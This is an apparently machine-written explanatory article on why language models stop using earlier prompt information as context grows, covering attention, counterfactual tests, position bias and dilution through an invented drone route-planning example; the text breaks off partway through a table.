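# How language models lose the use of earlier information as later inputs arrive

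## How a model uses its prompt and what counts as losing earlier information

A large language model writes text by predicting what comes next, one small unit at a time, from the text it has received so far. Training gives it general knowledge, but details specific to the task, such as who is asking, which rules apply and what happened ten minutes ago, have to come from that text. A fact or rule early in the text can stop affecting the model's output once more text arrives, even though nobody has deleted it. People call this forgetting, drift or context rot, but they use these names for several failures with different causes and fixes.

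An invented example will help to keep those failures apart. A planning assistant built on a language model helps the crew of a reconnaissance drone to choose routes. At 08:00 the crew tells it to keep every route at least 500 m from a certain hospital until a liaison officer lifts the rule. Position reports then arrive at 400 tokens a minute (a token is the unit of text a model reads and writes, often a word or part of one). At 08:40 an amendment widens the distance to 800 m. At 09:30 someone asks for the fastest route to a survey point. Nobody has lifted the rule, so 800 m is still in force, and there are three routes to choose from:

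- Route A takes 11 minutes and passes 300 m from the hospital.
- Route B takes 13 minutes and passes 600 m from it.
- Route C takes 16 minutes and passes 900 m from it.

The right answer is C. An assistant that answers B is acting as if it never received the 08:40 message, and one that answers A is acting as if there were no rule. By then the position reports alone total 36,000 tokens, 16,000 from before the amendment and 20,000 from after it.

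### What the model receives

The context is all the text a model can read when it produces its next token, and the context window is the maximum number of tokens the context can hold. Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* lists a window of 1 million tokens for the company's recent Claude models and 200,000 for the others. At 400 tokens a minute, the drone's reports would take more than eight hours to fill the smaller window and nearly 42 to fill the larger, so if the assistant gets the 09:30 question wrong, lack of room is not the reason.

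Anthropic's list of what counts towards the window includes the system prompt (the standing instructions that an operator places at the start), every message, tool results, tool descriptions, and the model's own output. A turn is one message from the user or a tool together with the model's reply. The model keeps no record of the conversation between turns, so each new request carries the earlier history along with the new message. For each answer, what the crew "told the assistant" is whatever that request contains.

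Many current models also write reasoning text before they answer. This text joins the context and shapes the answer, but it does not always stay there for the next message. For example, Anthropic's interface keeps earlier reasoning by default on Claude Opus 4.5 and later Opus models, and strips it on older ones. Suppose the assistant worked out at 08:45, only in its reasoning, that the hospital's helipad extends the protected area to the east. On one of the older models, that conclusion would be missing from the context by 09:30, although the messages it came from would still be there.

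The harness is the software that assembles the model's context, runs its tools and carries out its actions. Usage of the term varies, and according to Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), the field's vocabulary has grown faster than any shared understanding of it. An engineering page from Anthropic treats "harness" and "scaffold" as synonyms. It also distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome, which matters for testing. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the airline's database holds a reservation. In the drone's case, the model may write that it will keep 800 m of clearance but set waypoints that pass at 600 m, so a test has to check the waypoints.

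### How attention reaches earlier text

Inside the model each token becomes a vector, a list of numbers, and the vectors pass through a stack of layers. Attention is the operation in each layer by which one token draws on others. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, built the transformer around it, and the transformer is the design behind most language models since. For a single unit of attention, or head, let $H$ be the table of current vectors, with one row for each of the $T$ tokens in the context. Three matrices that the model acquired in training, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, turn $H$ into queries $Q = HW_Q$, keys $K = HW_K$ and values $V = HW_V$. The head then computes

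$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}+M\right)V$$

Each query and each key has $d_k$ numbers. The symbol $\top$ transposes the table of keys, so $QK^{\top}$ is a $T$-by-$T$ table with a score for each token that reads and each token it might read. A score is high when the reader's query and the other token's key point the same way. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the scores from growing merely because the vectors have many entries. The causal mask $M$ adds 0 to a score if the token to be read is the reader itself or an earlier token, and minus infinity if it is a later one. Softmax then replaces each score $s$ in a row with $e^s$ and divides by the row's total, so the weights in each row add up to one and later tokens get a weight of exactly zero.

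*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning that writes the mask into the formula as above, suggests reading it row by row. For the token at position $t$, the output is

$$o_t=\sum_{i\le t}a_{t,i}\,v_i,\qquad a_{t,i}=\frac{\exp(q_t\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{j\le t}\exp(q_t\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}$$

where $q_t$ is that token's query, $k_i$ and $v_i$ are the key and value of token $i$, and $a_{t,i}$ is the weight that token $t$ gives to token $i$. With only three readable tokens and scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0, the weights would be about 67%, 24% and 9%, and the output would be that mixture of the three values. A whole model runs many such heads side by side in every layer. The original had eight heads in each attention step and stacks of six layers; models today are far larger. From the vector at the last position, the model computes a probability for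 every possible next token.

The mask is there because the model writes from left to right, and *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) notes that it makes token-by-token generation possible in the decoder-only models now in general use. A token's key and value depend only on that token and the ones before it, so later tokens can't change them. Software can therefore compute them once and store them in what engineers call a key-value cache. At 09:30, the model can still read the hospital rule through the same keys and values it computed at 08:00.

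But the same fact means that the stored version of the 08:00 rule contains no trace of the amendment, so nothing in it marks "500 m" as out of date. The model has to use both passages to determine which one applies when it processes a later token, either in the question or in its own output.

Older designs had a cruder problem. The recurrent models that came before transformers carried the past forward in a state of fixed size, updated at each word. When Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018), in *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, fed one such model only the most recent stretch of a text, about 200 tokens did nearly as well as the entire history. Beyond the last 50 tokens the order of the words made almost no difference, though which words they were still did. Attention removed the bottleneck, since any token can read any earlier one in a single step. Vaswani and colleagues acknowledged a price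 for this, a loss of "effective resolution" because the output averages over many positions. (They also floated the idea of restricting attention to a neighbourhood of nearby tokens to save computation. In a layer of that kind a distant rule is out of direct reach, and its content has to travel through intermediate tokens.)

### A definition of effective use

Being readable and being used are different things, and the difference needs a definition that someone can check. Attention weights look like a ready-made one, but they are an unreliable proxy, because some tokens draw a lot of weight while passing on little that is specific to the prompt. It is safer to go by what happens to the output. An earlier fact is in effective use if changing it, and leaving everything else as it was, would change the output where it ought to. Write $f$ for the fact, $R$ for the rest of the context, $q$ for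 the question and $Y$ for the output. Then pick another value $f'$ for which the right answer is different, and ask whether

$$Y(f,R,q)\neq Y(f',R,q)$$

and whether each output is the right one for its version of the fact. If the 08:40 amendment said 550 m instead of 800 m, the right answer would move from C to B. An assistant that makes the same move has the amendment in effective use. The choice of $f'$ carries a good deal of weight here. With 850 m in the amendment C is still correct, so an assistant that had used the figure and one that had paid no attention to it could give the same pair of answers.

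The idea comes from causal inference. *MindCraft* (2025), which uses Judea Pearl's notion of a counterfactual, gives the example of a film review. If "great" is changed to "terrible" in "The movie was great" and the other words stay the same, the model's classification should change from positive to negative. Earlier studies of context used a coarser intervention, removing or scrambling text. Khandelwal and colleagues used this method, and *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?* (2021) extended it to transformers, shuffling and deleting words to measure how much usable information the longer context supplied.

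*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) applied removal to single sentences. It distinguishes contributive sources, which cause a model to make a statement, from corroborative sources, which support the statement. A source can support a statement without causing it. For example, an assistant might choose route C because a position report mentioned gunfire near B, and the amendment would then support the choice without having influenced it. Someone who checked only whether the answer agreed with the amendment would see nothing wrong, but the assistant would fly route B on a day with no gunfire.

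Removing a passage also tests something slightly different from changing it. An assistant might keep a generous distance from hospitals whenever the context contains any rule about them, without using the number in the rule. Deleting both messages would change its answer, but changing 800 to 550 would not, so deletion would wrongly suggest that the assistant had used the figure. Deletion can also leave behind text that makes little sense, such as an amendment to a rule that no longer appears. Khandelwal and colleagues recognised a version of this problem. Their model had never trained on scrambled text, so they treated the losses they measured as upper bounds.

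The definition depends on the final output, but a change in an earlier fact can push the model towards a different answer without changing that output. *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026) shows this in a model that was picking a whole number. The researchers altered its internal state in a way that favoured 15 over 17. Under one wording of the request, 17 led by 0.39 on the study's scale, the intervention reduced that lead by 0.42, and the answer switched to 15. Under another wording, 17 led by 10.93, the intervention reduced the lead by a similar amount, 0.36, and the answer remained 17. Only the route matters to the hospital, but for someone trying to repair the assistant it is useful to know whether the amendment influences the answer weakly or not at all.

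A graded measure picks up the weak pull. Fix one response $y$, made up of tokens $y_1,\dots,y_n$, and compare how probable it is under the original context $C$ and the altered context $\widetilde{C}$:

$$\Phi(y)=\sum_{t=1}^{n}\Big[\log p(y_t\mid C,q,y_{<t})-\log p(y_t\mid \widetilde{C},q,y_{<t})\Big]$$

Here $p$ is the model's probability for the next token and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the response before token $t$. If the model gives the reply $y$ = "Route C" a probability of 0.9 when the amendment reads 800 m and 0.1 when it reads 550 m, $\Phi$ is the natural logarithm of 9, about 2.2. A value of zero means the change made no difference to that reply's probability.

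*A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination* (2026) uses this measure and explains why the response has to stay fixed. If the model writes freely under both contexts, the two texts soon diverge, and each new token then depends on different preceding text as well as on the different rule. In *Production and Perception in LLMs*, Marklová, Milička and colleagues (2026) used the same method on poems. A model wrote the first 100 tokens of poems on 1,089 animals and pairs of animals. The researchers then replayed the same tokens after a different request and measured how much the probabilities changed. They changed by 0.010 on average after a reworded request to write the poem, and by 0.034 after a request to rate it.

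Holding the response fixed can hide the prompt's effect, however. Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, points out that after a model has written for a while, information about the prompt can be in the model's internal state or in the text it has already produced, where any reader could find it. Suppose the assistant's reasoning at 09:30 begins "the buffer is now 800 m". If a tester changes the amendment to 550 m but keeps that sentence, the route may well stay the same, because the sentence supplies the figure. The test then shows no effect, even though the original amendment affected the route through that sentence. To find out whether the amendment governs the route, the tester has to let the model rewrite its reasoning after the change and compare the final routes.

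### Four conditions

Now suppose the assistant answers B. The amendment did not govern the answer, and that can happen in three quite different ways.

The amendment may be absent from the context. This can be hard to notice because the people involved may be looking at a record the model never received. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a service that removes parts of a conversation on Anthropic's servers before the prompt reaches the model, while the customer's program keeps the full history. The crew's log would then show the amendment at 08:40, even though the prompt that reached the model at 09:30 did not contain it.

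Alternatively, the amendment is present with its keys and values intact, but the model does not retrieve it. Even when asked directly about the hospital, the model retrieves 500 m or nothing.

The model can also retrieve earlier information on request and still not apply it. For example, the assistant answers 800 m when asked for the current distance, then plans a route that passes at 600 m. Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, calls this combination "knows-but-violates". It is the least intuitive of the failures, because we usually assume that a person who can recite a rule has remembered it.

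The remaining condition is that the model applies the amendment, that is, has it in effective use. A correct answer does not establish this, because if fog had closed routes A and B that morning, the assistant would have answered C regardless of how it interpreted the rule.

Each of these conditions describes one fact in relation to one question at one moment. The same assistant might apply the 800 m rule when someone asks for "a safe route" and fail to apply it two minutes later when someone asks for the fastest one.

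### Three tests

Three tests help tell the conditions apart: changing the earlier fact, asking the model to repeat it, and restating the same rule in the latest message. For the drone example, they should give roughly these results.

| Condition of the 08:40 amendment | Route at 09:30 | Route if the amendment reads 550 m | Reply to "what distance applies?" | Route if the 09:30 message repeats the 800 m rule |
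|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent from the context | B | B | 500 m | C |
| Present, not retrieved | B | B | 500 m, or no figure | C |
| Retrievable, not applied | B | B | 800 m | C |
| Applied | C | B | 800 m | C |

The **counterfactual change** applies the definition of effective use directly. The tester copies the context, changes the amendment to 550 m, leaves the reports and the question unchanged, and runs the request again. If the route changes from C to B, the model was using the amendment. If the route is B both times, something went wrong, but the test doesn't show which of the three kinds of failure occurred. Models usually choose randomly among probable tokens, so the tester needs to run each version several times.

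The same information may appear in the context more than once. If the assistant replied "Understood, 800 m" at 08:41, editing only the crew's message leaves two conflicting figures in the context, and the assistant may take the figure from its own reply. Both messages must be edited to test whether the information matters, since editing one tests only whether that particular message does.

Where the tester can read the model's probabilities, this test can sometimes tell an absent amendment from an ignored one. Text that never reached the model cannot affect its probabilities, so editing the crew's log gives a $\Phi$ of zero, apart from numerical noise. Text that reached the model will nearly always shift them slightly, even when the answer stays the same. (It is quicker to inspect the request that the harness sent, if the harness keeps it.)

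In a **restatement probe**, the tester asks the model, as a side question, to repeat the constraints now in force. Kruthof did this after each of the first five turns of a conversation, using a separate copy each time so that the reply never entered the original. A reply left in the original would repeat the rules just before the model's next task and so alter what the probe was supposed to measure. For the drone, the tester would copy the context as it stands just before the 09:30 question and ask the model there what distance applies. If the model answers 800 m in the copy but gives a route through B in the original, it can retrieve the rule but has not applied it.

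The probe cannot show whether the model retrieved the rule while it was planning, because "What distance applies?" directs the model to the rule in a way that "what is the fastest route?" does not. Kruthof writes that since the original instructions are in the context throughout, recall on the probe "does not test memory", only whether the model can reproduce the constraints on demand. A failed probe can also mislead. One of his models scored 81.2% for accuracy on its final restatements, apparently because most of them had hit the output length limit. When he repeated them with a higher limit, the figure was 100%.

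The **matched pair** asks whether the trouble has anything to do with the rule's being old. The tester runs the same task twice, once with the rule only in the earlier history and once with the rule stated in the latest message. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, built a benchmark on this design for agents that use tools, and they count a failure only when

$$Y_E=\text{safe completion}\quad\text{and}\quad Y_I=\text{unsafe completion}$$

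where $Y_E$ is the result with the rule explicit in the current request and $Y_I$ the result with the rule available only from the history. To count as safe, a run must finish the task without breaking the rule in any step or in the final state. The first half of the condition does useful work. If the assistant chooses B even when the 09:30 message itself spells out 800 m, then perhaps it cannot work out distances from coordinates, or it gives speed priority over rules in general. Either fault might matter a great deal to the hospital, but the assistant has not lost any earlier information.

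The pair does not say why repetition helped. A rule in the latest message is closer to the answer, it occurs twice in the context instead of once, and its presence hints that it bears on the request. Any of these could account for the improvement, and a model that had failed to retrieve the rule would improve just as one that had failed to apply it would. Shen and colleagues narrow things down a little by running every pair with a short history and again with a long one. Writing $S$ for the rate of safe completion, they compute

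$$(S_{\text{long, history only}}-S_{\text{long, restated}})-(S_{\text{short, history only}}-S_{\text{short, restated}})$$

A negative result means that having to look back for the rule hurts performance more when there is more text to look back through. Testing this for the drone would mean repeating the pair at 08:45, when only 2,000 tokens of reports separate the amendment from the question.

Chance can also produce what looks like a loss. Suppose an assistant breaks the 800 m rule in one run out of ten, wherever the rule appears. In 9 of every 100 pairs of runs (0.9 × 0.1), it would keep the restated rule and break the old one, which satisfies the condition even though the rule's age made no difference. Counting the opposite pairs, in which the assistant breaks the restated rule and keeps the old one, corrects for this. Chance alone makes both kinds of pair equally common, so an excess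 of the first kind over the second points to a loss of earlier information.

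## How a fact's position in the prompt affects its use

Restating a rule in the latest message changes more than the rule's position. Isolating the effect of position requires moving one passage around the prompt while keeping everything else the same. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment of this kind. Most later work on position starts from this paper, but the models it tested are long out of date, so its exact figures are not reliable predictions for a current assistant.

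### The U-shaped curve

The multi-document task imitates a system that gives search results to a language model. The prompt contains 10, 20 or 30 Wikipedia passages of at most 100 tokens each, followed by a question that someone had typed into Google. Exactly one passage contains the answer, and the rest are distractors that a retrieval program chose because they resembled the question. The researchers varied the position of the answer passage and counted a reply as correct if it contained an accepted answer. They also tested each model with only the answer passage, and with no passages at all, so that it had to rely on what it had learned in training.

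With 20 passages, or about 3,000 tokens, the percentages of correct answers were:

| Model | Answer in 1st passage | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | No passages | Answer passage alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 75.8 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 63.2 | 56.1 | 88.3 |
| Claude-1.3 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 48.3 | 76.1 |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 53.7 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 56.3 | 31.5 | 81.9 |
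| LongChat-13B (16K) | 68.6 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 52.5 | 55.0 | 35.0 | 83.4 |

Accuracy forms a U when plotted against the fact's position, with an advantage at the start (primacy) and at the end (recency). GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy fell 22 points when the answer moved from the first passage to the tenth, where it was slightly lower than with no passages at all. Only GPT-3.5-Turbo and its long-window version fell below their scores without passages. At their worst, Claude-1.3 was still more than 7 points above its score without passages, and the two open models were at least 17 points above theirs. The depth of the dip also varied a lot, and was between 4 and 5 points for Claude-1.3 and MPT.

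GPT-3.5-Turbo could answer more than half of the questions in this task from what it learned in training, so a correct answer does not show that it used the prompt. The second task rules out prior knowledge by using random identifiers. The prompt lists 75, 140 or 300 pairs of them, and the model is given one identifier and has to return its partner. Both versions of Claude-1.3 were nearly perfect wherever the pair was in the list. GPT-3.5-Turbo (16K) fell to 45.6% accuracy at its worst position in the longest list, which was about 16,000 tokens long.

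The model scored 100% on the same lists when the requested identifier appeared before the list as well as after it. This is probably because the causal mask prevents the tokens of a pair from attending to a question that comes later, so a question placed only at the end cannot affect how the model processes the list. The same change had little effect on the curve for the Wikipedia questions. In a live session, information normally arrives before the question, and nobody in the drone's crew knows at 08:40 what someone will ask at 09:30.

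Liu and colleagues also tested whether the content or order of the distractors explained the curve. The curve still appeared when they replaced the distractors with random passages, and when they shuffled the distractors and told the model that the order was random. GPT-4 did better than the other models on a sample of 500 questions, but its curve had the same shape.

### What later tests changed

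Other researchers did not always find the dip. Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, noticed that the studies which found it had used prompts of up to about 6,000 tokens, while one that used about 100,000 had not. The models' windows differed as well, so they measured length relative to the window:

$$L_{\text{rel}}=\frac{L_{\text{input}}}{L_{\max}}$$

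They tested six open models with windows from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, among them Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B. Each prompt contained a short relevant passage at the start, middle or end of irrelevant text, and the whole filled between 6% and 100% of the window. The model then judged a statement true or false. Some statements only required it to find one fact, and others required it to combine several. Writing $a_F$, $a_M$ and $a_L$ for accuracy with the passage first, in the middle and last, they defined

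$$\text{primacy}=a_F-a_M,\qquad \text{recency}=a_L-a_M$$

A U-shape requires both primacy and recency to be positive. All six models showed one as long as the input took up no more than half of the context window. Past that point, primacy dropped steeply while recency held up, and on the fact-finding questions the models did worse with the fact at the start than in the middle. With its window completely full, Llama 3 70B was best at combining facts when the passage was at the end, less good when it was in the middle and worst when it was at the start.

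The paired questions also suggest that position mainly affects whether a model retrieves the fact. Depending on the model, accuracy on the matching reasoning question was 72% to 82% when the model had found the fact and 35% to 52%, no better than guessing, when it had not. Once a model had found the fact, position made much less difference to its reasoning, and for some models almost none. Position is therefore unlikely to explain why a model recites a rule correctly and then breaks it.

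The effect may be smaller in working systems. Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, studied retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search program picks passages for the prompt. They first rotated one relevant passage among four irrelevant ones that rarely led the model to attempt an answer. Qwen 2.5 7B was right 80.8% of the time with the relevant passage first, 79.0% with it second and 82.7% with it last. Accuracy still followed a U shape, but a shallow one, and the largest difference they report in such tests is about 5 points. They then compared five ways of ordering passages returned by real search pipelines, including two designed around the positions the model uses best. None differed significantly from a random shuffle, and Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy stayed between 74.3% and 75.5% across all five.

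These models use some slots better than others, but search programs also return passages that look as if they contain the answer and don't. With the stronger search programs, more than 60% of questions had at least one highly distracting passage in the top ten. A good slot increases the influence of a misleading passage as much as that of a helpful one. Qwen's probability of attempting an answer when it should have declined was 36% to 44% with a strong distractor at either end of the prompt, and 28% to 34% with the distractor in a middle slot. An ordering that puts helpful passages in good slots tends to put misleading ones there too, and the two effects roughly cancel.

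That is good news for someone who runs a search service and cares about average accuracy over many questions, at least with prompts of five or ten passages. It is less comforting for the hospital. The amendment stands in one place, and an average over other people's questions does nothing for it. The drone's context even has its own misleading passage in a favoured slot, because the outdated figure of 500 m stands near the start. (Models may also prefer the first or the last of several competing values, which is a separate effect from position.)

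### The architectural account

The attention formula contains no penalty for a fact's being in the middle of the prompt. One group of papers attributes models' poorer use of such facts to the stacking of layers. Their argument also relies on the transformer's residual connection, through which each layer adds its output to the vector it received instead of replacing it, so some of the old vector passes through unchanged.

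Take a model that nobody has trained. Its weights are random, so no query matches one key better than another in any systematic way, and each token spreads its attention evenly over itself and everything before it. For three tokens the attention weights are

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\ \tfrac12&\tfrac12&0\\ \tfrac13&\tfrac13&\tfrac13\end{pmatrix}$$

After one layer, the last token has drawn equally on all three. In the next layer it again averages three vectors, but these are now mixtures. Token 1 contributes to all three, token 2 to two, and token 3 only to its own. The bottom row of $M^2$ shows that 61% of the influence on the last token comes from token 1, 28% from token 2 and 11% from token 3. Further layers shift the influence further towards the start.

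In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that with attention alone and bounded weights, all influence shifts to the first token in the limit as the number of layers grows. Trained models don't show such an extreme bias, and they left this mismatch as an open problem.

The residual connection largely resolves this. Suppose that half of each token's vector passes through each layer unchanged, so that the matrix becomes $N=\tfrac12 I+\tfrac12 M$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. The bottom row of $N^2$ is then 32%, 24% and 44%, so the middle token has the least influence even before any training.

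Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, works this out for $H$ layers and a long prompt. Let $\alpha$ be the share of each update that comes from attention, and let $x$ be a token's relative position, from 0 at the start of the prompt to 1 at the end. For every token before the last, the influence on the final position is

$$\rho_H(x)=\sum_{m=1}^{H}\frac{(-\ln x)^{m-1}}{(m-1)!}\,\binom{H}{m}\,\alpha^{m}(1-\alpha)^{H-m}\qquad(0<x<1)$$

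Each term of the sum covers the paths that go through attention in $m$ layers and skip it in the rest. The factor $-\ln x$ grows without limit towards the start of the prompt, which produces the primacy half of the curve. Only the last token receives an additional share of $(1-\alpha)^H$, from the one path that skips attention in every layer.

The derivation leaves out the feed-forward parts of each layer, which process tokens one at a time, and assumes that attention is spread evenly, as it is with random weights. To test the formula, Chowdhury gave 2,048 tokens to an untrained Qwen2-0.5B, a model with 24 layers, and computed how strongly the final vector responds to a small change at each position. The results had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the formula. Removing the model's position encoding, which represents the order of tokens, made almost no difference. The valley was deeper in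 the trained model, where the ratio between the most and least influential positions was roughly 1,000, compared with roughly 100 in the untrained one.

But the untrained curve differs from the one Liu and colleagues measured in how far the advantage at the end extends. In the formula, only the very last token has this advantage, and that token is normally part of the question or a marker that opens the model's reply. Before it, influence declines steadily from the start of the prompt, so the last document would have less influence than any other. Chowdhury observes that the trained model spreads the advantage over the final 10% to 15% of tokens, which it learned to do in training. The architecture at random weights therefore explains primacy much better than it explains the kind of recency that would help a model use a recent position report.

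Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, start from trained models instead. They let the balance between the two paths differ from layer to layer,

$$R^{(t)}=(1-\lambda_t)\,I+\lambda_t A^{(t)}$$

where $A^{(t)}$ describes how layer $t$ moves information between tokens and $\lambda_t$ is the strength of attention in that layer, which they measure in each model. Multiplying these matrices together gives a predicted influence for every position. Their proofs assume that a later token never gives more of its weight to any opening stretch of the prompt than an earlier token does. Under that assumption, the causal mask shifts influence towards the start with every added layer, stronger residual connections shift it towards the end, and so does a position encoding that favours recent tokens. This last force acts on a whole stretch of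 recent text, so it could supply the broader recency that the untrained model lacks.

They compared prediction and measurement on ten models with 3 to 176 billion parameters, mostly with prompts of only 256 tokens. The mean error was 0.09, so influence would have to move by 9% of the prompt's length, on average, to turn the predicted profile into the measured one. Without residual connections, the error was 0.62. When they strengthened or weakened the attention path in six models, influence moved in the predicted direction in all 24 comparisons. Chowdhury objects that the argument is partly circular, because the values of $\lambda_t$ come from trained networks and may already reflect the effects of training. This objection is fair if the aim is to isolate the effect of the architecture, but it matters less if the aim is only to describe how influence is distributed in the models people use.

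Huan and Yuan (2026) give the most cautious account in *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers*. They treat the stack of layers as a continuous flow and track each position's influence as the model trains. Masking gives early positions more routes to the output, and residual connections can preserve an advantage for positions at the end, but neither guarantees a U-shape for every setting of the weights. They prove that a U-shape does follow under certain conditions. Chowdhury calls the effect a "structural inevitability", which therefore fits the random weights he studied but is too strong for trained ones. He partly concedes this by adding that training might overcome the effect.

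All three papers measure or model influence, meaning how much small changes at a position affect the output. Chowdhury says that his measure is not retrieval accuracy, and Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the link to task performance for later work.

### The training account

The rival explanation is that models learn the curve because it helps them predict their training data. In ordinary text, the next word often depends on the words just before it and sometimes on something much earlier. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle* (not the 2023 paper with the same main title), tested the idea by training models from scratch on two tasks from the psychology of memory. People who hear a list of words also tend to remember its beginning and end best.

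Each task used lists of 64 random nouns. In free recall, the model had to repeat the whole list in any order, so every position mattered equally. In running span, it had to repeat the last $n$ words, with $n$ between 1 and 7, so only the end of the list mattered. The researchers trained two sizes of GPT-2 and a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion parameters on 100,000 lists.

When trained only on free recall, all three models recalled nearly everything and showed primacy by tending to start from the beginning of the list. When trained only on running span, they developed recency. The GPT-2 models trained on both tasks together produced a U-shaped accuracy curve. A version of the experiment in which the models filled in missing stretches of a sequence, which is closer to ordinary training, gave similar results.

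Recency follows directly from the exercise that rewards it. Primacy is harder to explain, since free recall favours no position, and Salvatore and colleagues point to the architecture. A recurrent network, which processes text from left to right as GPT-2 does, developed primacy on free recall. T5, whose encoder lets each token attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones, did not. They also disrupted the layers that gave very high attention to the first token (an "attention sink", which receives attention despite carrying little content). This removed the GPT-2 models' U-shape on the combined exercise but had no significant effect on running span.

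Instruction fine-tuning does not seem to be what makes models favour the start of the prompt, although its examples usually begin with an instruction and so might teach this. Liu and colleagues found a U-shape in MPT-30B both before and after this fine-tuning, so the bias must come from somewhere earlier.

### What would decide between the accounts

The two sides agree that primacy depends on left-to-right processing. They disagree about what causes recency, and about whether a model with the usual mask and residual connections could learn to use the middle of the prompt as well as it uses the ends.

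The Llama model's results count against the strong architectural view. After training on both exercises, it recalled the list almost perfectly at every position, although it has the same mask and residual connections as other models of its type. Training on free recall alone gave the same result, even in the small GPT-2. Evidently, some positions can have more influence than others at the start of training without leaving a dip in accuracy at the end. However, the list had only 64 nouns, far fewer than the tens of thousands of tokens in a long prompt.

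Chowdhury's formula also leaves out the size of the context window. It depends on relative position and the number of layers, so it predicts the same curve for a prompt that fills a tenth of the window and one that fills all of it, but Veseli and colleagues found that the curve changes shape when the prompt fills around half the window. They suspect this happens because models see many more short sequences than long ones in training, but they did not test the idea.

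A decisive experiment would train one architecture from scratch on long texts in which the needed fact is equally likely to appear anywhere, then measure both influence and accuracy by position. If accuracy in the middle stayed low however long training continued, the architecture would be the cause. If both curves flattened, the initial bias would be one that ordinary data don't correct. Accuracy could also flatten while influence kept its U-shape, which would mean that the architectural papers had described a real effect that doesn't limit retrieval. Chowdhury proposes experiments along these lines, such as giving extra weight in training to facts in the middle. The reverse experiment would keep the data fixed and vary the strength of the residual connections, as Herasimchyk and colleagues did, but measure accuracy as well as influence.

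### The hospital rule and its amendment

Suppose the crew's opening brief is 2,000 tokens long and the hospital rule is at token 500. The position reports add 36,000 tokens, so the context at 09:30 holds 38,000. The original rule is then 1.3% of the way in (500/38,000), and the amendment, at token 18,000, is 47% of the way in.

Neither message ever moves, but their relative positions change as the context grows:

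| Time | Tokens in context | Position of original rule | Position of amendment | Share of a 200,000-token window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 08:40 | 18,000 | 2.8% | 100% | 9% |
| 08:45 | 20,000 | 2.5% | 90% | 10% |
| 09:30 | 38,000 | 1.3% | 47% | 19% |
| 11:00 | 74,000 | 0.7% | 24% | 37% |
| 12:05 | 100,000 | 0.5% | 18% | 50% |

The amendment starts in the best position, then moves back through the middle of the prompt as reports arrive. If someone tests the assistant at 08:45 and it applies the 800 m rule, that is weak evidence that it will still do so at 09:30. The original rule is never in the middle once the reports start arriving. In the 20-passage experiment, the original rule would have been in the first passage and the amendment in the tenth, where GPT-3.5-Turbo did worst.

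At 09:30 the context fills 19% of a 200,000-token window and under 4% of a million-token one, well inside the range where Veseli and colleagues found the U-shape. If their result carries over to the assistant's model, which is uncertain, the amendment's position makes the assistant more likely to miss it than the original rule. The assistant would then be expected to choose route B, which satisfies the original 500 m rule but not the 800 m amendment. A tester could check whether position is responsible by keeping the context at 38,000 tokens and moving the amendment to 10% or 95% of the way in, always after the original rule. If the assistant chooses C with the amendment at 95% and B with it at 47%, the amendment's age or position affects whether the assistant uses it. If the assistant chooses B wherever the amendment is, the error has another cause.

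The order of risk reverses when the context fills most of the window. In a 64,000-token window, the same 38,000 tokens would fill 59% of the space, and the opening rule could be at greater risk than the other fact. With a 200,000-token window, the session doesn't fill half the window until 12:05, and with a million-token window, reaching that point would take nearly 21 hours.

For most of a session on a large context window, an opening instruction is in one of the best positions in the prompt. Position effects mainly affect what people say in the middle, so they cannot explain every failure to follow an opening rule. If the assistant proposes route A at 09:30, it is ignoring a rule that appears 1.3% of the way into the prompt, and the tester should look for other causes, starting with the amount of text that has arrived since the rule was given.

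## How a growing prompt weakens the effect of earlier text

The drone assistant's context holds 2,000 tokens when the crew finishes its opening brief and 38,000 at 09:30. The hospital rule is unchanged, but each attention head now divides its weight among nineteen times as many tokens. Dilution is the resulting fall in an earlier passage's share of attention. It is easy to calculate for a single head but much harder to observe in a whole model, and it explains only part of the trouble models have with long prompts.

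### Dilution in one attention head

Treat the rule as a single token. Suppose that a head gives every other token the same score $s$ and gives the rule a higher score, $s+d$. If the head can read $n$ tokens, softmax gives the rule a weight of

$$w=\frac{e^{s+d}}{e^{s+d}+(n-1)\,e^{s}}=\frac{e^{d}}{e^{d}+n-1}$$

With a lead of $d=8$, $e^d$ is about 2,981. At 2,000 tokens the rule's weight is 2,981/(2,981 + 1,999), or about 60%. At 38,000 tokens it is 2,981/(2,981 + 37,999), or about 7%. The scores are the same in both cases, and only the number of competitors differs. To keep the weight at 60%, the lead would have to grow by $\ln(37{,}999/1{,}999)$, or about 2.9.

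The effect depends heavily on how large the lead was to begin with:

| Tokens in context | Weight if $d=8$ | Weight if $d=12$ | Weight if $d=16$ |
|---|---|---|---|
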